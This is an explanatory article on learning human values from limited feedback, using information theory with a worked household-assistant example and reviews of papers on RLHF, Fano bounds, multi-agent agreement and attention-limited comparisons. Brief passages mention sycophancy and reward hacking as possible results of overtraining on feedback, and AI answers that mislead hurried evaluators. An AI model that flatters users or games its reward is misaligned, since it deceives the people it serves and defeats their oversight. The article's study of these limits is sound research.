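# Learning human values through a limited feedback channel

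## Learning values by asking, and how a limited channel is measured

Reward learning is a family of methods in which a machine works out what a person wants from that person's answers, choices or corrections. The alternative is for a programmer to write a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, but nobody knows how to write one for most everyday tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted that a simple rule that roughly captures cleaning a table or scrambling an egg will often produce behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the person. They instead showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which was better, fitted a reward function to the replies and trained the machine to score highly on it. A version of this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became the central method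 for fine-tuning large language models (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

All methods that learn values by asking people are limited by how many questions people can answer and how much information they can put into each answer. Information theory, the mathematics of communication founded by Claude Shannon in 1948, treats any path from a sender to a receiver as a channel and measures how much information it can carry. The same measurements apply when the sender is a person and the message is what that person values.

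### A household assistant asks one question

Take a household assistant that does the shopping and does not know how its owner trades money against time. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose there are only two possibilities: the owner values an hour at £10, or at £30. Each possibility is a reward function, since each fixes how bad it is to spend a given amount of money and time. Before asking anything, the assistant gives each a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are its prior. (All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration.)

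A query is a question that the system puts to a human. Here the assistant asks whether the owner would rather pay £20 for delivery or spend an hour going to the shop. An owner whose hour is worth £30 should choose delivery, and an owner whose hour is worth £10 should go to the shop. People answer carelessly, though, so suppose that either owner gives the fitting answer 80% of the time. The owner says "delivery". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of hearing that answer if it were true, then divides by the total:

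P(£30 an hour, given "delivery") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The updated probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, are the posterior.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. It is the sum of p log₂ p over all the possibilities, with the sign reversed, where p is the probability of each. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. The assistant began with one bit and now has about 0.72. The answer "shop" would have reduced the entropy by the same amount, so the question provided 0.28 bits on average. This average reduction is the mutual information between the answer and the reward function. A perfectly reliable owner would have provided the whole bit. If the assistant repeats the question and the owner's errors are independent, the second answer provides only about 0.18 bits, because the assistant can already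 partly predict it. Channel capacity is the most information that an answer can carry on average, given its noise. For an answer with two options that is wrong one time in five, the capacity is 0.28 bits. The assistant received that much only because it started from even odds.

### Where the answers come from

The 80% in the example was an assumption. The usual way to derive such a figure is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into scores, in which the odds of preferring one option depend only on the difference in reward:

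P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give even odds, and a difference of about 1.4 gives odds of four to one, which is the owner's 80%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Under this formula alone, people almost never err when the difference is large enough. Christiano and colleagues expected their raters to slip sometimes, however obvious the choice, so they assumed a 10% chance that a reply was random. A random reply is wrong half the time, so at least 5% of answers are errors and a two-way answer can carry at most about 0.71 bits.

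In this model, only differences in reward affect the answers, so adding the same amount to the reward of every outcome changes no answer. No number of comparisons could reveal the addition, even if the answers contained no noise. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would distinguish it from every other candidate. If it is not identifiable, no amount of asking can remove all the uncertainty.

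The assistance game gives the machine a reason to seek the answers that the Bradley–Terry model only describes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who are both scored by the human's reward function. Only the human knows that function, the robot starts from a prior that both players know, and each sees the other's actions. The robot therefore scores better by learning and the human by teaching, so learning and teaching don't have to be added as separate goals. Christiano and colleagues describe their clip-comparison system as an instance of this game in which the human can only state preferences.

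How much the robot learns from an answer depends partly on whether the human is trying to inform it. In one game from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human cares about paperclips only slightly more, with weights of 0.52 and 0.48. If the human ignores the robot's later choice, they make two paperclips. A robot that began with all weightings equally likely infers a clear preference and makes 90 more paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human made one of each instead, their own two items would be worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understood the signal would make 50 of each, worth 50.

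### Which reward, and which action

The household assistant can be unsure which reward function is true and still be sure what to do. If the shop offers delivery for £5, both possible owners want it, so the entropy over the best action is zero even though the entropy over reward functions may be a full bit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) argues that ambiguity does no harm when every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same outcome in the application at hand. This condition may no longer hold when the application changes. If delivery costs £20 next week, the same uncertainty can lead to a mistake.

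Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a way to measure that harm. They consider all the reward functions that the feedback leaves equally plausible, calculate how much the ambiguity could reduce performance in a particular application, and recommend the choice with the best worst-case result across those functions.

Choosing an action can also take far fewer bits than identifying a reward function. If the assistant has only eight possible actions, three bits are enough to name the best one, however many reward functions are possible. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) studies a learner that acts on hypotheses drawn at random from its current beliefs, and derives limits on its cumulative losses that scale with the entropy of the best action. In *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition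 & Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) consider learning the whole decision problem, meaning both the rewards and how the world works. Identifying it exactly requires the problem's full entropy in bits, which may be far too many to obtain, but a learner that tolerates some error can aim for a simplified version and needs fewer.

In the £20 delivery example, with the posterior at 0.8, delivery is £10 better than the shop with probability 0.8 and £10 worse with probability 0.2. Its expected advantage is £6, so an assistant that has to choose now will order it. A perfectly reliable answer would prevent a £10 mistake one time in five, so it is worth £2. This is the value of information: how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the person answers a question first. If answering is more than £2 worth of bother for the owner, the assistant does better not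 to ask, even though 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain.

Some researchers want that leftover uncertainty to last, because a machine that may be wrong about the goal has a reason to defer to a human, including on whether to switch it off. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) discusses a robot that typically chooses not to act after losing confidence in its reading of the situation. Other researchers want to remove the uncertainty, because a robot that does not act does not help and, as Lazzati and Metelli point out, an algorithm that settles on the wrong member of a plausible set may fail at the task. The household assistant somewhat complicates both views. It was uncertain but acted anyway, so uncertainty alone does not produce deference. For a machine to defer, its uncertainty must be relevant to the decision, and the benefit of getting the human's judgement must outweigh the drawbacks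 of asking.

### Three separate limits on feedback

"Limited feedback" can mean that each answer says little, that answers come slowly, or that there will only ever be so many of them.

The information in one answer depends on the number of possible replies and on the noise. A two-way comparison carries at most one bit. Ranking five options has 120 possible results and can carry up to 6.9 bits, but it takes longer and leaves more room for mistakes. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) compares reward models for the two formats on a simulated robot arm, using preferences from a vision-language model (an AI system that takes in both images and text). It uses the Bradley–Terry model for pairs and the related Plackett–Luce model for lists.

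Speed depends on how long each question takes to answer. The contractors Christiano and colleagues hired took 3 to 5 seconds for an average query, or 12 to 20 answers a minute, but they were judging clips one or two seconds long. Comparing two tax plans would take longer. Multiplying answers per second by bits per answer gives the information rate.

A query budget is a limit on the total number of questions. A collection of 1,000 clips contains 499,500 possible pairs, too many for anyone to label, so methods of this kind request a fixed number of comparisons in each round, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* explains. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human queries for their simulated robotics tasks. If we treat each query as a two-way choice with the 5% error above, the answers could have carried at most about 500 bits in total.

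In practice, easing one of these limits can make another worse. Casper and colleagues note that employers often pay evaluators by the example, which rewards cutting corners, so getting more answers per hour can mean getting less information from each. They also describe a trade-off, on a limited budget, between collecting feedback efficiently and including long conversations in the data.

A slow channel and a small budget both make answers scarce on any given day, but only the budget limits the total. A channel that provides one answer a minute with no end date can eventually supply any number of answers, so it delays the learning of fixed values without capping it. A budget of a thousand answers is still a cap even if they all arrive in one afternoon.

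### How fast people give information

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews experiments and competition records spanning most of a century and estimates that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. For example, a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, with five characters a word, makes ten keystrokes a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. The paper's other estimates range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Zheng and Meister consider many of these figures accurate only to within a factor of two.

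*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains such a rate as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can eliminate each second, so what counts depends on the task. When the task is typing, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not.

Speech seems to carry information faster. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading short texts aloud, and multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. The rate averaged about 39 bits a second, with a standard deviation of about 5. It varied less between languages than speaking speed did, because languages with more information per syllable tend to be spoken more slowly. Much of the gap between 39 and 10 comes from the method, which estimated how predictable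 a syllable is from the one before it in the same word and so left out the help a listener gets from grammar and topic. Zheng and Meister make the same criticism and, assuming one bit per character of English, put a comfortable narration speed at 13 bits a second.

At 10 bits a second, a working year of 2,000 hours comes to 72 million bits. Answering one two-way comparison a minute over the same hours gives 120,000 answers and at most 120,000 bits, which is 600 times fewer. Even at the contractors' pace of 3 to 5 seconds an answer, with no breaks, the maximum would be between 1.4 and 2.4 million bits.

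Neither the 72 million nor the 120,000 measures information about values. The typist was copying someone else's manuscript and the speakers were reading prepared texts, so almost none of those bits concerned what the person wanted. Comparisons are at least about what the person wants, but a question whose answer the system can already predict provides almost no information. A channel also can't deliver more information than there is to learn. A year of perfect answers would give the household assistant only one bit about the price of its owner's hour, because its prior contained only one bit of uncertainty.

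Richer models of what people want contain much more information. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies an assistance game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible settings of the reward function, where most earlier work had ten or fewer. If all of them were equally likely, the entropy would be about 1,330 bits. A person answering one comparison a minute would need about 22 hours to supply that many bits, even if they made no errors and every question split the remaining candidates exactly in half. At the typist's rate, it would take a little over two minutes if every keystroke were relevant.

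## Why a rate limit slows the learning of fixed values but does not stop it

Suppose the household assistant has to choose among 2²⁰ reward functions, about a million, instead of two. It starts by giving each the same probability, so it has 20 bits of uncertainty. Its owner, whose values don't change, answers yes-or-no questions and gets one in ten wrong at random. These numbers are invented too. In this simplest case, the number of answers limits how much the assistant can learn, and the speed of the answers only affects how long the learning takes.

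### The most that n answers can teach

An answer that is wrong one time in ten has a capacity of 0.531 bits: the one bit of a perfect answer, minus the 0.469 bits of entropy in whether the owner slipped. The assistant can choose each question in light of the earlier replies, but every reply passes through the same noise, so no reply can lower the entropy by more than 0.531 bits on average. Adding up the replies gives a limit:

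entropy left after n answers ≥ starting entropy − n × capacity

Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, proved a limit of this kind for a system that learns one user's preferences by offering a few options and asking which is best. They assume that the user has a true answer to each question, and that the noise garbling it depends on nothing else about the user or the earlier replies. A reply therefore provides exactly as much information about the user's preferences as about the true answer to that question. They also showed that the system can't do better than to always ask the question it expects to reduce entropy the most. If the system can invent the options it offers, this policy comes within a constant factor of the limit.

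The assistant needs at least 38 answers to be nearly certain, since 20 divided by 0.531 is 37.7. That takes four days at ten answers a day and more than five weeks at one a day. At the pace of the contractors who judged video clips for Christiano and colleagues, it takes two or three minutes.

Without errors, 20 answers would be enough. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, start from the classical result that the best strategy in twenty questions needs, on average, a number of questions between the entropy and the entropy plus one. They then let the respondent lie up to a fixed number of times. When all the candidates are equally likely, each permitted lie adds roughly the logarithm of the entropy, which is 4.3 questions here, so four lies bring the total to about 37. An owner who errs 10% of the time makes about four mistakes in 38 answers, so modelling an unreliable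 person with a fixed number of lies or with an error rate gives nearly the same total.

Asking more people would shorten the learning time. *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) describes a result for several people who answer questions about the same unknown target. Together they can reduce the entropy in one round by at most the sum of their capacities, and questioning them in sequence does no better on average than questioning them all at once. Two equally reliable people who wanted exactly the same things could therefore supply the 20 bits in 19 rounds.

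Prior knowledge helps by reducing the number of bits the answers have to supply. If the assistant had read enough about people like its owner to narrow the million candidates to 256 equally likely ones, it would have 8 bits to learn and need at least 16 answers.

### When the answers lead to the truth

The rate limit only sets a maximum speed of learning, so it takes a separate argument to show that the assistant eventually learns the true reward function. When the true function and one false rival predict opposite answers to a question, a correct reply multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by nine, because the true function gives that reply a probability of 0.9 and the rival gives it 0.1. A mistaken reply divides the odds by nine, but correct replies are nine times as common, so over many such questions the odds grow by an average factor of about 5.8 per question. A run of mistakes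 can set the assistant back, but the law of large numbers makes a lasting reversal less and less likely. Since the list of rivals is finite, the same argument applies to all of them together, and the posterior probability of the true function approaches one.

This argument depends on three conditions. First, the true reward function must have a non-zero prior probability, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Second, for every rival function, the assistant must keep asking questions whose answers would have different probabilities if the rival were true. No such question exists when the reward function is not identifiable, which happens in more cases when people compare options with limited attention. Third, the values must stay fixed, because earlier answers become outdated when values change.

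The assistant also needs a correct model of the owner's errors, and those errors have to be independent from one occasion to the next. If the owner misreads one question the same way every time, asking it a thousand times will only make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

Convergence can be fast under suitable conditions. Pallone and colleagues describe a 2011 result by Nowak in which the chance of learning the wrong preference ordering falls exponentially with the number of questions. They add that this guarantee is weakened by a factor that grows with the square of the number of alternatives. The guarantee is therefore less useful when a person will answer only a few questions about a long list.

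With infinitely many candidates, learning may have no guaranteed finishing time. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) measures a class of reward functions by its alignment dimension, the largest number of response pairs for which every possible pattern of preferences is matched by some reward function in the class. If there is no largest number, then for any sample size fixed in advance, the class allows far more independent preferences than the sample can cover, and no learner succeeds on the whole class. The household assistant avoids this problem because its list of candidates, though long, is finite.

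### If only ten answers will ever come

If the owner can answer only ten questions in total, the answers provide at most 5.3 bits, so on average at least 14.7 bits of uncertainty remain. Waiting doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

Fano's inequality turns leftover entropy into a minimum chance of error. Suppose the assistant names its best guess and someone tells it whether the guess is right. That news is worth at most one bit. If the guess is right, no uncertainty remains, and if it is wrong, at most 20 bits remain. The entropy before the news can therefore be no more than 1 + 20 × (the chance of error), which rearranges to:

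chance of picking the wrong function ≥ (14.7 − 1) / 20 ≈ 0.68

In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) describe Fano's inequality as the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving that no algorithm can beat a given limit, and arguably still the most widely used.

In this example the real chance of error is much higher than 0.68. Ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible patterns, and the assistant makes one guess for each pattern, so it can guess at most 1,024 of the million functions. It will be wrong at least about 99.9% of the time.

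Fano's reasoning is more useful when a near miss is good enough. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends the inequality to the chance that an estimate lands within a chosen distance of the truth. Suppose each reward function belongs to a group of 1,024 that serve the owner about equally well. Counting answer patterns no longer rules out success, because 1,024 guesses could cover all 1,024 groups. But a guess in the right group still leaves up to 10 bits of uncertainty, and a guess in the wrong group leaves up to 20. With 14.7 bits remaining, the chance of choosing the wrong group is therefore at least 0.37. This is due to noise in the answers, since with ten perfect answers the chance could be zero.

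A learner that can only ever acquire a fixed number of bits may therefore do better to aim for the right group than for the exact function, but the loss from doing so grows with use. Arumugam and colleagues give an upper bound on such a learner's total loss. The part of the bound that comes from exploring grows with the square root of the number of attempts, while the part that comes from settling for a simplified target grows in direct proportion to the number of attempts. An assistant that stops learning after ten answers may repeat the same mistake every week, while one that keeps receiving answers, however slowly, can correct it.

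### Cao's floor under feedback

Cao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Bottleneck* that a limited channel sets a minimum error that more data cannot reduce. If this applied to the household assistant, a rate limit would do more than delay its learning.

In Cao's model, a person giving feedback first forms a judgment from their underlying values and then expresses it as a label, a rating or a choice. Both stages can lose information. A person may not work out what they want in a complicated case, and even if they do, a thumbs-up conveys little of it. The whole channel can carry no more information than the stage with the smaller capacity, which Cao suspects is usually the judgment stage.

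To get the floor, Cao imagines M possible targets, each with its own matching action. The right action has a loss of at most ε, and an action that matches some other target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. If all M targets are equally likely, Fano's inequality gives:

average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (capacity + 1 bit) / log₂ M)

When the right-hand side is negative, the floor is zero. If there are a million targets, any mistake has a loss of 1, and the only feedback is one yes-or-no answer carrying 0.531 bits, the average loss is at least 0.92. Reducing it to 0.1 would require at least 17 bits of feedback. Cao concludes that the necessary capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of targets, so a system that must serve many different values needs a channel with more capacity.

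Cao pairs this with an upper bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained system does on new cases than on its training data. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average loss on new cases ≤ average loss on m training cases + √((KL + log(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here KL measures how far training has moved the system from a starting distribution chosen without seeing the data. Cao shows that, on average, KL is at most m times the channel's capacity, plus terms for what the context reveals about the target, what the system memorises about its particular sample, and how well the starting distribution was chosen.

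This ceiling is less informative than the floor. The number of examples multiplies the capacity in the numerator and appears again in the denominator, so it cancels. For our yes-or-no channel, the capacity term alone leaves an allowance of about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, no matter how many examples the system has seen, and this allowance grows as the channel improves. A real system may do far better, because its KL may be far smaller than the maximum. Cao also notes that the floor and the ceiling apply to the same quantity only under matching conditions. For example, the training data must come from the same mixture of targets that produced the floor.

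Based on the model, Cao warns that once a system has extracted the useful signal from the feedback, further training tends to fit quirks of the channel. Cao suggests that this may help explain sycophancy, where a system tells people what they want to hear, and reward hacking, where it scores well without doing what people wanted. Both have other possible explanations, and the theorem doesn't show which explanation is right.

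### What happens when the answers are pooled

Cao's claim that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound" depends on the formal model's assumption that the m labels in the training set are about m separate targets, each drawn independently. In that model, the system chooses an action for one target after seeing one piece of feedback about it.

If a million strangers each have a different 20-bit wish and each answer one yes-or-no question, their answers do almost nothing to help the assistant identify the wish of the next stranger, who also gives one answer. The floor of 0.92 is correct in this case, and it stays at 0.92 even if the assistant first questions another million strangers.

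The household assistant has one owner with one lasting set of values, so every answer concerns the same target. The information in n answers can reach n × 0.531 bits, and that total replaces the capacity of a single answer in Cao's formula. The floor then falls as answers accumulate:

| Answers from one owner | Most information received (bits) | Least entropy left (bits) | Least chance of choosing wrongly, by Fano |
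|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 14.7 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 15.9 | 4.1 | 0.15 |
| 38 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |

Cao's theorem still holds after this change if "feedback" means the whole transcript of an owner's answers. But the capacity of a transcript grows with its length, so collecting more labels from the same person is one way to raise capacity. The theorem doesn't support the broader idea that extra labels are useless for learning one person's fixed values.

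Pooling can't remove the floor if every label loses the same information. Cao treats the judgment behind each label as a fresh one, with its own independent loss of information. If the owner instead formed one simplified picture of their own values years ago and answers every question from it, more answers would bring the assistant closer to that picture but wouldn't reveal anything it leaves out. If the picture contained only 12 of the 20 bits, the chance of error would stay at 0.35 or more even after a million answers. Whether more labels help therefore depends on whether people's errors vary from answer to answer or come from a lasting gap in what they know about themselves. This is partly an empirical question, and Cao lists measuring the capacity of real feedback channels as a priority for future work.

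### Many agents and many objectives

The limits so far concern one system that learns from a person. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies a group of N agents, humans and AI systems, who have to agree on M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents have different private information about the actual state and may start with different priors. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores for every objective differ by no more than a tolerance ε.

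Nayebi proves that there are cases in which any method of reaching agreement needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as:

M × N² × log(1/ε)

The formula leaves out a constant factor, so we can use it to compare cases but not to calculate the number of bits for any one of them. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of bits needed, and having ten times as many agents requires a hundred times as many bits. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the requirement. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, because the list of objectives could be exponentially long, and recommends agreeing on a small set of values first.

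The agents in this proof are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and send messages without noise. Each also knows which states every other agent can tell apart. Nayebi argues that if agreement takes a lot of communication even for them, it can only be harder for real people and machines. That is a fair reason to study ideal agents, but the proof concerns worst cases. It shows that some combinations of objectives and beliefs need this much communication, but not whether ordinary human values are among them.

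The N² factor may also overstate the growth. An earlier version of Nayebi (2025) derives it by finding the number of bits that one pair of agents needs and adding this up over all pairs. This is straightforward if each message has one recipient. But the agents in the model broadcast their messages, so one message may serve many pairs, and the sum could count the same bits several times. If so, the true growth might be closer to N than to N². The dependence on the number of objectives doesn't rely on this step.

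Nayebi's formula counts the total bits, regardless of how fast they arrive. Nayebi also gives a procedure by which the ideal agents reach agreement after a finite number of messages, so a slow channel would delay their agreement without preventing it. The number of messages grows with the size of the state space and as the seventh power of the number of agents.

Agents with limited computing power may still be unable to meet a finite requirement in practice. Nayebi considers two such agents with one objective, a shared prior and very loose tolerances, including a loose limit on how far their exchanges may differ from those of ideal reasoners. Even in this small case, the guaranteed upper bound on the number of steps is a number with more than ten trillion digits. The bound applies to one procedure, and a better procedure might need far fewer steps.

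Agreement is also a different goal from learning what someone wants. Two agents with the same mistaken evidence agree without exchanging any bits. The household assistant would need the 20 bits about its owner's values even if the two expected the same score from every plan they had discussed so far.

### Asking a model of the person instead

Because people's answers are scarce, developers often train a reward model on them and then query the model instead, as Christiano and colleagues did with people's comparisons of video clips. A reward model can process millions of queries a day, but this does not necessarily remove the limit on human feedback.

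By the data-processing inequality, a reward model's replies can't contain more information about the owner's values than the answers it was trained on, if the model has no other source of information about the owner. The owner's values affect the answers, the answers shape the reward model, and the model produces the replies, so each step can preserve or lose information about those values but can't add any. A reward model trained on ten of the owner's answers starts with at most 5.3 bits about the owner's values, and after a million replies the assistant still has at most 5.3 bits. Cao uses the same inequality to show that a trained system's parameters contain no more information about people's targets than its training data did.

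Treating the model's replies as new evidence can make the assistant far too confident. In the earlier example with only two possibilities, the owner gives the fitting answer 80% of the time and said "delivery", which justifies odds of four to one. Suppose the assistant trains a model on that answer, asks the model the same question ten times and gets "delivery" every time. If it counts these replies as ten independent answers from the owner, it will multiply the odds by four each time and arrive at odds of more than a million to one. The replies add no new information about the owner, so the evidence still supports only four to one, and the assistant will be wrong in one case out of five.

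A reward model built from a language model trained on a large body of human writing may already contain information about what people like the owner tend to want, even if the owner never provided it. The assistant could learn this information by querying the reward model. The information still came from people, through their writing, and the amount available is limited by the training data.

Even a model with no outside knowledge can make the owner's existing answers more useful. It can quickly apply them to thousands of new situations that the owner would never have time to judge. If the model is well calibrated, the assistant can also use it to skip questions whose answers are too predictable. Each answer it does ask for then provides closer to the full 0.531 bits, but the owner still has to give that answer.

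## Comparisons made with limited attention

In the example of the household assistant with a million candidate reward functions, the owner was known to get one answer in ten wrong, whatever the question. But real people notice some differences more easily than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) works out what a learner can infer when the accuracy of each comparison depends on how much attention the person gave it, and the learner doesn't know how much that was. Some uncertainty about the reward function can then remain no matter how many answers the learner gets.

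### What an even split can mean

Suppose the assistant asks its owner, who lives beside a river, to choose between two home insurance policies, one of which excludes flood damage in the small print. The owner would strongly prefer the other policy after reading both documents in full, but an owner who only skims them sees similar summaries and might as well choose at random.

Xing's target is the deliberative reward, meaning the value a person would give each option after taking in everything relevant. The answers depend on it through this formula:

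log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so an even split has log-odds of zero. The default covers tendencies unrelated to the options' merits, such as picking the first option or the one in a familiar format. Attention is a multiplier that can be zero but not negative. With a default of zero and attention of one, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

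The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of the information it requires. If that cost is proportional to the mutual information between the facts and the choice, the best strategy has log-odds of this form, and attention equals one divided by the cost of a unit of information. An obvious mistake is easy to spot and gets high attention, while a flaw in the small print gets little. The derivation holds only under certain conditions, so Xing treats the formula as an assumption motivated by the theory.

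If the owner picks each policy half the time, the policies may be about equally good, or the owner may not have noticed the difference. A default that happens to cancel a real difference would also produce an even split. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split can only mean that the policies are about equally good. Xing is most concerned about unnoticed differences, because hurried evaluators miss flaws like those in a fluent but subtly misleading answer from an AI system.

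### How quickly information disappears

If the owner is almost equally likely to choose either option in a comparison, the answer has nearly one bit of entropy, but if the owner is choosing at random, it contains no information about the owner's values. A learner that looks for questions with unpredictable answers may therefore choose the ones its owner is giving little attention to.

When attention is low, Xing shows that the information in an answer is proportional to the square of attention. Take the owner who was right nine times in ten, and let their attention fall while the reward differences stay the same. The last column gives the minimum number of answers needed to supply the 20 bits that separate a million candidates. (These are illustrative calculations from the formula, with no default.)

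| Attention, relative to the original | Correct answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 1/2 | 75% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 1/4 | 63% | 0.052 | 382 |
| 1/10 | 55% | 0.0087 | about 2,300 |

The first halving of attention cuts the information by a factor of 2.8 and the second by 3.6. With further halvings the factor approaches four, so at low attention the information is roughly proportional to the square of attention.

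When attention is limited, even finding out which of two options is better takes many answers. Xing proves that a test with an error rate of at most α needs at least 4(1 − 2α)² / (attention × difference)² answers. If attention times difference is 0.1, people choose the better option 52.5% of the time, and a test with a 5% error rate needs at least 324 answers. With a tenth of the attention, it needs at least 32,400. Xing also applies Fano's inequality to whole sets of reward functions and finds that the total information people attended to limits how much can be learned, however many labels they produced.

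As long as the assistant knows how attentive its owner is, and the attention isn't zero, this is only a delay.

### Why only the product can be learned

The delay becomes permanent when the assistant doesn't know the owner's level of attention. Suppose the owner chooses one policy 60% of the time over a very large number of answers, which gives log-odds of 0.41. With no default, this could be a reward difference of 0.41 seen with attention of 1, or a difference of 4.1 seen with attention of 0.1. Both predict a 60% share, so the assistant can't tell them apart however many more answers it gets.

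Fisher information expresses this in general. It measures how sharply the probability of an answer changes when an unknown quantity changes slightly. With two unknowns it is a two-by-two matrix. Writing β for attention, Δ for the reward difference and q for the probability of choosing A, and separating the rows with a semicolon, the matrix for one answer is:

q(1 − q) × [β², βΔ ; βΔ, Δ²]

The matrix's determinant is proportional to β² × Δ² − (βΔ)², which is zero, so the matrix has rank one and the answer provides information about only one combination of the two unknowns. If Δ rises by 1% and β falls by about 1%, their product stays the same and so does the probability of every answer. Repeating the question a thousand times multiplies the matrix by a thousand, but the determinant is still zero. If the default is also unknown, there are three unknowns, but the rank is still one.

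How much this matters depends on what else the assistant can assume. If attention is the same for every question and there are no defaults, the assistant can rank the rewards correctly without knowing the level of attention, but it can't determine their overall scale. It could also learn the value of an hour by varying the delivery price until its owner chose each option equally often. If attention differs between questions but is never zero, and there are still no defaults, the majority answer to each question is right, but the size of the majority may be misleading. The assistant would then know which policy is better but not whether the difference justifies a higher premium.

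If the defaults are unrestricted, the answers don't determine even the ranking of the rewards. Xing's one-line proof is that, for any rewards and any levels of attention, each default can be set to reproduce the observed log-odds. Fitting a larger reward model to the same answers doesn't solve this problem. A Bayesian prior can make some explanations more probable than others, but that preference comes from the prior.

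Such ambiguity has sources besides limited attention. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that even unlimited feedback about a single environment can leave several reward functions possible.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Most reward learning ignores attention and fits Bradley–Terry scores anyway. Xing gives a small example in which this reverses a ranking. Options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, people compare each pair equally often, and there are no defaults. B and C might be two plans with the same layout, so that C's flaw stands out, while A has a different layout and is hard to compare with either. One version of Xing's numbers is:

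| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Votes for the better option, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88 |

In every pair, people choose the better option more often. But when they compare all pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each option's total number of wins. A has 60 + 60 = 120 wins, and B has 40 + 88 = 128. The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the fit ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 53% of the time, although people chose A over B 60% of the time. More votes would make these scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

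The three majorities give the correct ranking, so the mistake comes from forcing three comparisons onto one scale. On a single scale, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C, but here the sum is 2.4 and the direct comparison gives 0.4. Xing proves that one set of scores can match all the log-odds exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The part that no set of scores can match is the cyclic component, which accounts for 31% of the total squared log-odds in this example.

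### A test on votes between language models

Xing looked for a cyclic component in data from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The dataset contained 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and then took the largest group of models connected by those pairs. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

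The cyclic share was 4.2%. Chance produces some cycles, so Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and simulated the votes 2,000 times, assuming those scores were exactly right. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of the simulations. Under that assumption, the probability of a share of at least 4.2% was 0.008.

This is good evidence against a single scale, but the departure is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. The result also depends somewhat on how ties are counted. When Xing counted them as half a win for each side, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the effect was no longer significant once the analysis also included pairs with few votes.

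Xing is also cautious about what causes the cycles. The votes combine many prompts and people, and combining different preferences can create cycles even if everyone pays full attention. The data also include only pairs the platform chose to show.

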